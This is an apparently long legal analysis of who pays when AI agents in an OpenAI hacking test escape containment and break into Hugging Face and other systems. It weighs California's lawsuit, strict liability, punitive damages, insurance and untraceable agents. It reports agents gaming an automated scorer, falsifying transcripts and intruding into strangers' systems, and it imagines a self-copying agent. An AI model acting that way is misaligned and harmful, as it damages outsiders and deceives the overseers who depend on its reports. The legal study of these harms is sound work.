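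A 2020 case is a better guide to what a judge might do. A California court found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted about 275,000 violations and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. If OpenAI had sent misleading safety statements to 100,000 Californians (an invented number), the penalty at the same rate would be $125 million.

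Judges must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant can afford. These factors could raise or lower the rate. If the judge counted only losses of control, the penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the injunction would matter far more.

### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

Traditional public nuisances include blocking a road and filling a neighbourhood with smoke. Under California law, the state generally has to show that:

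- the defendant caused or helped to cause something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property
- it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people
- the interference is substantial
- the interference is unreasonable, usually because the harm outweighs the social value of what the defendant was doing

California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing let agents into outside systems, and that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of testing that way. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services.

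OpenAI can object that an intrusion into one company is a wrong to that company, not to the public. The agents reached only five customer datasets at Hugging Face. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations, but receiving a notice did not mean that the agents had broken in. The state also warns of possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. A court can stop a nuisance before it happens, but the state would have to show that the threat is real, not just possible. Evidence about the incidents that OpenAI has described only to investigators could therefore be very important.

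Some courts also worry that public nuisance can be stretched to cover almost any social problem. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI could not make this argument about what happened in July, since it was running the agents itself. California's courts have also been more willing to extend public nuisance. In 2017 an appeal court there held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

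OpenAI may argue that elected politicians, not judges, should decide how AI companies test their models. It has used a similar argument before. In 2025 an AI safety advocate named Hunt sued to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures, and public nuisance was one of his five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt writes in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI responded by calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

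This objection is weaker against California's suit, which is over intrusions that have already happened, and stronger against a detailed injunction. The state's legislature has required AI developers to report certain incidents, but has not told them how to build a test environment. A judge who ordered them to build one in a particular way would be making technical choices that the legislature left to the companies, and might make them badly.

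Finally, California is objecting to testing without adequate safeguards. OpenAI could say that its tests have great social value because they reveal dangerous abilities before criminals can use them, and that is a good defence of testing. But if OpenAI could have learned nearly as much with a second model reviewing risky actions, leaving out that model had little social value.

### OpenAI's reply that the state singled it out

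OpenAI says California "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. There is some truth in this, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases. But OpenAI cannot avoid a penalty just by pointing out that other companies had the same problem. The allegation about misleading statements also depends on what OpenAI told the public, not on what happened at its rivals.

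The reply is more convincing about the injunction, because if a judge made only OpenAI slow down and add safeguards, its competitors could carry on as before. California could reduce this problem by investigating them too. Bonta told TheWrap's conference in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

California has little reason to be hostile to the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

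### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

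Their legal argument resembles LASST's. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and say they had to divert resources from other work. But they are mainly concerned about future catastrophes, and use the break-ins as evidence that the companies cannot control their models. The groups also quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

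A company does not break the law by admitting that its work is dangerous, however alarming Amodei's estimate is. If courts treated such warnings as confessions, executives would stop giving them. The proposed ban on more capable models would leave in use some that can already attack strangers. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, when it took part in the July break-in. A judge would also have to decide whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking counts as "more capable".

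### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The case is mainly about harm to people who use ChatGPT, including children.

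In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. This request comes closer to the problem of autonomous harm, but an injunction normally has to address the wrong the claimant sued over, so Florida will need to explain how oversight of new models would protect ChatGPT's users. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry. The pause makes an order seem less urgent, though OpenAI can end it at any time. The request was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

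| Proceeding | Main concern | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Autonomous harm | OpenAI called it meritless in September |
| California v. OpenAI | Autonomous harm | No ruling shortly after the filing on 16 November |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Future catastrophe | Filed on 12 November |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users | Injunction request pending on 12 November |
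| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users | Filed in October |
| Inquiry by 15 states | Autonomous harm | States have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records |
| Inquiry by 42 attorneys general | Advertising, personal data and children | Subpoena served on 12 June |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Practices across the AI industry | Open in mid-November |

The eight states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Like Florida, they also want an order that covers more than ChatGPT. It would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure those models share human values.

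The inquiry into OpenAI by 42 attorneys general also has little to do with autonomous harm. Its subjects include advertising, health data and the company's dealings with children and older people (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI after the July break-in, however, are investigating the break-in. Their demand that OpenAI preserve its records could help every other claimant, because a company that destroys evidence after such a demand risks serious penalties in court.

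### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

The Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in deals directly with harm caused by an AI system acting on its own. A Senate committee can demand documents and question executives in public, but it cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests. Its findings could still lead to new laws.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole AI industry, though Detrow and Myrow warn that such investigations can take years. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban. It more often obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Such an order would come too late to punish anyone for what happened in July, but it would make a similar failure much more expensive.

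## Liability without proof of fault, and insurance

Anyone who sues over the July break-in under existing law has to prove that people at OpenAI were careless or knew what their agents were doing. In a few situations, the law requires neither. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, and the keeper of a tiger is liable for its bites, however careful the employer or keeper was. Lawyers and legislators have proposed similar rules for the companies behind AI agents.

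### Why an employer pays for a break-in

Weil explains that OpenAI would have had to pay for a break-in by a human employee even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The employer chose the work and profits from it, and can usually afford damages that the employee cannot.

An employer may have to pay for harm caused by an employee even if it forbade the conduct. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver swung across the road to block a rival's bus. His employer had expressly told drivers not to do this, but it still had to pay for the damage because he was doing his job, though badly. OpenAI's specification for its models forbids attacks on strangers, but that ban would not have helped the company if the attacker had been an employee.

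Under vicarious liability, someone must first commit a legal wrong, and the law then makes their employer answer for it. Weil writes that AI systems are not legal persons and owe no duties to anyone, so they cannot commit a legal wrong for the company to answer for.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) is more hopeful for victims. It thinks general principles of agency law point towards holding the company responsible, and that California's AB 316 rejects the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. But AB 316 only removes a defence and does not give an AI agent a duty it could breach, so Weil's reading seems closer to current law. However, judges created vicarious liability and could extend it without new legislation.

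There is a good argument for liability without proof of fault. In *Tort Law and AI*, Lim and Morgan (2024) argue that the law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates the same risk as the old one, and that victims should not lose rights when it replaces existing ways of working. At present, a security firm that replaces ten human testers with ten AI agents is no longer vicariously liable for harm done in the testing.

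Legislators could supply the missing first step by placing legal duties directly on AI agents, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. Agents could have these duties without having any rights. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attach consequences to what an AI system does without making the system a legal person.

### The assigned task and the model's own agenda

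If AI systems did have legal duties, Weil would still not make a company pay for everything its agents did. In his analogy, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by being too rough at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would pay for an agent's misconduct in pursuit of its assigned task, but probably not for misconduct in pursuit of an unintended goal that the model acquired in training.

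Weil puts the July break-in on the company's side of this line, because the agents were trying to get a top score on the test OpenAI had set them. He wrote this the same month, before OpenAI and METR published different accounts of the agents' motives. If the agents were looking for answers, as OpenAI says, Weil's conclusion follows easily.

According to METR, most of the agents were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were still trying to pass the test, so Weil could reasonably say that OpenAI should pay. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit flaws in software, and the score only measured how well they did that. An agent that already has an answer and breaks into a company to avoid losing marks for how it got that answer is no longer doing much of the task. Getting marks by any means may itself be a goal that training produced and nobody intended.

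Courts have decided many cases involving mixed motives. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of someone hired to move furniture who hits a car on the way to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself. California's test is also broader than Weil's line, because the employee need not have meant to serve the employer. It depends on whether the conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to count the loss as a cost of the business. Under that test, OpenAI would probably have to pay whichever account of the motives is right, because it is not very startling for agents in a hacking test to hack the wrong target.

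A rule that depends on motive would also be hard to apply. The evidence is in transcripts that the defendant holds, and METR found that agents had falsified some of them.

A more serious problem is that Weil's line would excuse the developer in the most dangerous cases. The nightclub did not make its bouncer jealous, but a model's goals come from its developer's training. If a model acquires its own agenda, the developer had the best chance of preventing it. The exemption makes more sense for a business that bought the agent and had no way of knowing about it.

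### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer two ways to deal with laws that require intent. First, the law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a law requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, a court could ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

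They justify this by arguing that intent requirements exist because people who could be punished for honest mistakes might avoid doing valuable things, such as criticising politicians. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit will not silence it.

But the people who run the program do have liberty to protect. If courts applied the second idea to the federal anti-hacking act, a crime that requires intent would require only carelessness, and someone whose shopping agent accessed the wrong database might face prosecution. The idea is easier to accept in a civil claim for clean-up costs.

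Ayres and Balkin also write that people should not get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This principle supports more than a test of reasonableness. An employer must pay for a human employee's break-in even if the employer was careful, so a careful operator that pays nothing for an AI agent's break-in owes less than it would if a human employee had done it.

Congress is considering something close to their second idea. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October 2026. Despite the headline, the bill would hold companies liable, not agents. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent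 could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The only serious dispute under such a law would be about the safeguards. That would help victims a great deal, but they would still have to prove fault.

### Tigers, dynamite and reservoirs

Strict liability would remove the dispute about safeguards. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of the most capable AI models like blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals, which can hurt people even when everyone is careful. He points out that in July OpenAI had rules against hacking, training to make its models follow them, and an isolated test environment, and the agents got out anyway. This example has been less convincing since August, because the more careless OpenAI turns out to have been, the less the break-in shows about dangers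 that care cannot remove.

American law makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the kind of harm such animals tend to do. Under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner is strictly liable only if she knew or had reason to know that her dog was unusually dangerous. The dog rule would be a sensible compromise for AI agents. A developer would be strictly liable for a model only once the developer had reason to know that the model tended to break out, as OpenAI did by 5 July at the latest.

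For abnormally dangerous activities, courts in California weigh six factors.

| Factor | An escaped agent |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Arguable: agents have broken out repeatedly, but often without hurting anyone |
| Harm likely to be great | Unclear: the known losses are modest, but a similar attack on a hospital could kill people |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed: OpenAI's ordinary protections sharply reduced attacks but did not eliminate them |
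| Activity is uncommon | Yes for hacking tests on the most capable models, no for everyday agents |
| Unsuitable place | Arguable: a sealed network is the equivalent of a remote quarry, and OpenAI's was not sealed |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Unlikely for testing in general, more likely for testing without available protections |

A judge, not a jury, would decide whether AI development counts as abnormally dangerous. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that treating some AI development this way would be a modest step for the courts, but that he does not expect them to take it for any kind of software as things stand. Strict liability of this type also usually covers physical harm, so a victim whose only loss is the cost of cleaning up might recover nothing.

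English law has a related rule that someone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk. In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through old shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine nearby. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay for the damage.

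Some of this fits an AI agent well. OpenAI collected the agents for its own purposes, and an agent trained to hack is likely to do mischief if it gets out. Later judges added that the use of the land must be extraordinary, which a hacking test with hundreds of agents probably is. It is less clear that anything escaped, because the model may never have left OpenAI's computers and may only have sent commands to other people's. The claim would fail because English courts treat the rule as a protection for land and what is on it, and a copied code repository is neither. The rule would not help in Australia, because the High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994.

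### Whether to run the test at all

The economist Steven Shavell made the best-known argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence law encourages people to be careful, but careful people don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they have no financial reason to do less of a risky activity. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. A court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

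Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test is worth $100,000 to the developer but, even when run carefully, has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $200,000. Under negligence, the careful developer pays none of it and runs the test. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $200,000 for a test worth $100,000, so it will find a safer test or do without.

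Liability without proof of fault can discourage safety tests that also help other people. Suppose a test would reveal a danger, saving the developer $100,000 and everyone else $300,000. The test is worth $400,000 in total and somebody ought to run it, but a developer that pays for all of the harm and receives only a quarter of the benefit will not. Weil accepts that liability does not solve this problem, and suggests prizes and government subsidies for safety research. Governments could also pay for valuable tests, which would be fairer than the present arrangement, in which the companies that the agents break into subsidize the tests by bearing the harm.

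Strict liability also leaves the victim to prove causation. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because both companies found matching credentials. If agents from three developers visit a server in the week its files disappear, barring the developers from pleading reasonable care does little to help the owner, who must still show whose agent caused the loss.

Small developers have a different complaint, which is that a $20 million judgment is small for OpenAI but would close most start-ups. It would also close a small demolition firm, but the law still holds that firm liable without proof of fault because its dynamite is as dangerous as anyone else's. Legislators can reasonably exempt weak models, which do less harm, but an exemption for a small company with a powerful model is harder to justify.

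### The bills in Rhode Island and New York

Weil's ideas have reached two state legislatures. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a developer would be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if two conditions are met:

- The AI system caused an injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.
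- The user, or an intermediary that modified the system, neither intended this nor brought it about through negligence.

Some wrongs require a particular state of mind when a person commits them. In these cases, the court would presume that the AI system had that state of mind if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against this presumption, but could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states. The bill therefore combines vicarious liability with Ayres and Balkin's presumption.

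The second condition has an odd effect in an internal test, because the developer is also the user. OpenAI could escape strict liability by arguing that its own negligence caused the break-in. This would normally be a foolish defence, because it would help the victim prove a negligence claim. But it might be worth trying against a victim whose negligence claim would fail because its loss was purely financial.

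In return, the bill would give developers an absolute defence, even against ordinary negligence claims, if their model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If an AI driver was as careful as a good human driver, its maker would owe nothing, even if the maker had carelessly left out a cheap improvement. The defence would not help a developer whose agents had hacked a stranger, since no careful human tester does that.

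When a customer runs the agent, the bill makes the developer pay only if neither the customer nor an intermediary was at fault. The European policy group interface would instead shift liability gradually from the user to the developer across five levels of autonomy. That is fair in principle, but a court would have to decide how autonomous the agent was before anyone knew whom to sue. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that developers or users would be liable. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

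New York's version, summarised in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), covers only harm to non-users caused by models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceed a computing threshold. Rhode Island's has no cost or computing threshold and treats as developers some companies that only adjust an existing model, so it could apply to a very small firm.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. A Rhode Island committee recommended further study of that state's bill in March 2026, according to BillTrack50, and New York's bill went back to committee in January. In October, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

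### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being careless. In the United States this rule applies only to commercial sellers, as Weil notes in his AXRP interview, so it does not cover a model that a company built and used only internally. Even when a product is sold, a claimant who challenges its design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving negligence. OpenAI's own commercial safeguards would be a good candidate for that alternative, but only in a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it sold.

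The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence.

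The directive would do nothing for Hugging Face, even if the break-in had happened a year later. Only human beings can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

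According to the preamble, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but not if the agent copied its medical records. A company also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which covers most internal tests.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. National laws can also differ on a defence that matters for AI. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a country may remove this defence in some cases.

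A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have been more useful to a business. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have helped them get evidence about high-risk AI systems and link the fault to the harm. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore has to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

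### Losses too large to pay

Even perfect strict liability stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when nobody is left to sue, as with human extinction. If a developer is worth $50 billion, a disaster that costs $100 billion and one that costs $1 trillion are equally bad for its shareholders.

Weil's answer is to charge the company for the disaster it risked when a smaller accident happens. Let N be the expected cost of the uninsurable disaster, which is its size multiplied by its probability when the company made its decision. Let p be the probability that the same decision leads to a smaller accident for which a victim can win damages. The company will pay the extra damages, D, only if the smaller accident happens. For its expected payment to equal the harm that it risked, p × D must equal N:

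D = N ÷ p

| Invented numbers | Likely small accident | Unlikely small accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a $1 trillion disaster | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected uninsurable loss (N) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Probability of a smaller accident (p) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Extra damages (D) | $500 million | $100 billion |

The company could probably pay in the first case but not in the second, where the threat would therefore not work. Weil recognises this limit. He writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable disaster, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, such damages probably cannot deter the worst risks.

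The full formula shares N among several victims. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected. If the only possible accident has probability p and causes a loss of C, then C<sub>T</sub> is p × C and the first fraction becomes 1 ÷ p, as in the simpler version.

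The second fraction measures how closely this kind of accident is tied to the disaster. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected loss also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the compensable accidents. With an E<sub>P</sub> of 0.2 and an average of 0.5, the $500 million in the table would fall to $200 million. The company therefore gets no reward for preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the large danger alone.

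Weil thinks the risk of disaster in July may have been small, since the agents seem to have had no goal beyond the test. But he adds that once OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and containment had failed, their narrow goals were the only safeguard left.

The law makes this proposal very difficult to carry out. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and an extra $500 million for a $20 million loss would be 25 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone a disaster would kill.

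Weil doesn't expect judges to change this. He notes that A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that damages should rise with a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability, so that a company held liable one time in four would pay four times the harm. Courts did not adopt this approach. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limits.

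The extra damages would also be hard to set in practice, because they depend on a tiny probability that is no easier to measure here than under the Hand formula. The award could be $5 million or $500 million depending on whose estimate the jury accepts. Large extra damages would also give a company more reason to stay silent when its victim does not know who attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, did not know until 20 July. Any such law should substantially reduce the damages for a company that promptly identifies itself.

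### Who would insure a developer

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that their victims get paid. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would require the same of the leading AI developers, with more cover as their models become more dangerous. He wants the requirement to start when a company begins using a model internally. A requirement that started only when a model went on sale would not have applied to the research model.

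An insurer might also lead a developer to work more safely. It could refuse to cover a hacking test unless a second model reviews risky actions, much as a fire insurer requires sprinklers. But the insurer would need to know which precautions work, and insurers have far less experience with AI agents than with fires.

Weil believed in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. California also bars companies from insuring themselves against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay the extra damages Weil proposes out of its own funds.

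Insurers are also becoming more cautious. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that exclusions were becoming more common as losses grew. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them may have no cover for its AI agent's mistakes, and often won't notice until it makes a claim.

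Anthropic warned investors about some of these costs in its October filing for a stock market listing. It wrote that the limits on liability in its customer contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that customers might sue even if they had configured or supervised the agent, and that the possible harms include bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances. Companies list risks in such filings even when they think them unlikely, so the warning is not a prediction. The contractual limits would not bind third parties.

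### Nuclear power as a model

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying the nuclear solution to AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of nuclear liability cover in Europe: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from several governments together. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. If one plant's own insurance runs out, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Under a similar scheme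 for AI, Anthropic and Google would have a financial interest in the security of OpenAI's test environment.

Weil rejects the cap. He thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, because a company has no reason to worry about harm beyond the limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* has a good reply, which is that bankruptcy already works as a cap, so victims would be better off with a legal limit well above what the company could otherwise pay, backed by compulsory insurance. This holds only if legislators set the limit that high and keep raising it. If a developer's value grew from $10 billion to $1 trillion, it could pay far more, and a fixed cap would spare its shareholders losses that the company could afford to cover.

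Making only the developer liable would also simplify lawsuits, because victims would not have to work out whether a software supplier or an outside evaluator had contributed to the harm. But the supplier would have less reason to fix its product.

The proposal covers only catastrophes, so it would not have applied to Hugging Face. Even for larger accidents, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an insurable AI incident, which is much harder to recognise than a radiation leak.

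### Agents whose operator cannot be found

All of these rules need a defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to modern companies and Hindu idols. The law has always dealt with them through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

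In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), P. A. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, imagines such an agent, named "Lucy". It begins in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, opens a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls, and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has yet documented an agent like Lucy, but that no technical barrier prevents one. In July, by contrast, the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue.

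Some people hope to solve the problem by identifying agents. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, which is meant to let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, roughly as the domain name system and security certificates help show who runs a website. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would have a federal standards agency find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

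Identification would help when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake. It would help much less when an agent is already breaking in, since the July agents used other people's credentials and probably would not have shown their own. Drivers can also use someone else's number plates, but an agent without identification is harder to spot than a car without plates because it can pass for a person using a browser. The companies that rent out servers are better placed to check, because even Lucy needs a computer to run on and has to pay for it.

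Compensation funds pay victims when no one can identify the person or company responsible. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. A similar fund for AI could collect a levy from developers, pay victims of untraceable agents, and recover the money from any operator identified later.

The fund would have to guard against false claims. The Bureau generally won't pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless someone was also seriously hurt, because drivers could too easily damage their own cars and blame a stranger. A company could just as easily blame an unknown agent for a human hacker's work or its own lost files. A levy also makes careful developers pay for careless ones, though the fund could charge developers with worse records more. The fund could also take a share of punitive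 damages, as several American states already do. This would address the complaint that Weil's proposal gives a windfall to a single victim.

Lopez proposes an AI credit system. If it worked like credit reports for people, an agent would build a record of its conduct, and server companies and payment services could turn away agents with a bad record or no record. That might isolate Lucy without anyone having to find its maker or decide whether it is conscious.

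But an agent with a bad record can copy itself under a new name, whereas a person cannot easily change identity after a bankruptcy, so a credit system for agents would have to make a good record slow or expensive to acquire. It also would not compensate victims unless agents had to leave a deposit. A deposit large enough to cover a break-in at Hugging Face would exclude nearly every agent without a wealthy backer, and if an agent had one, victims could sue the backer.
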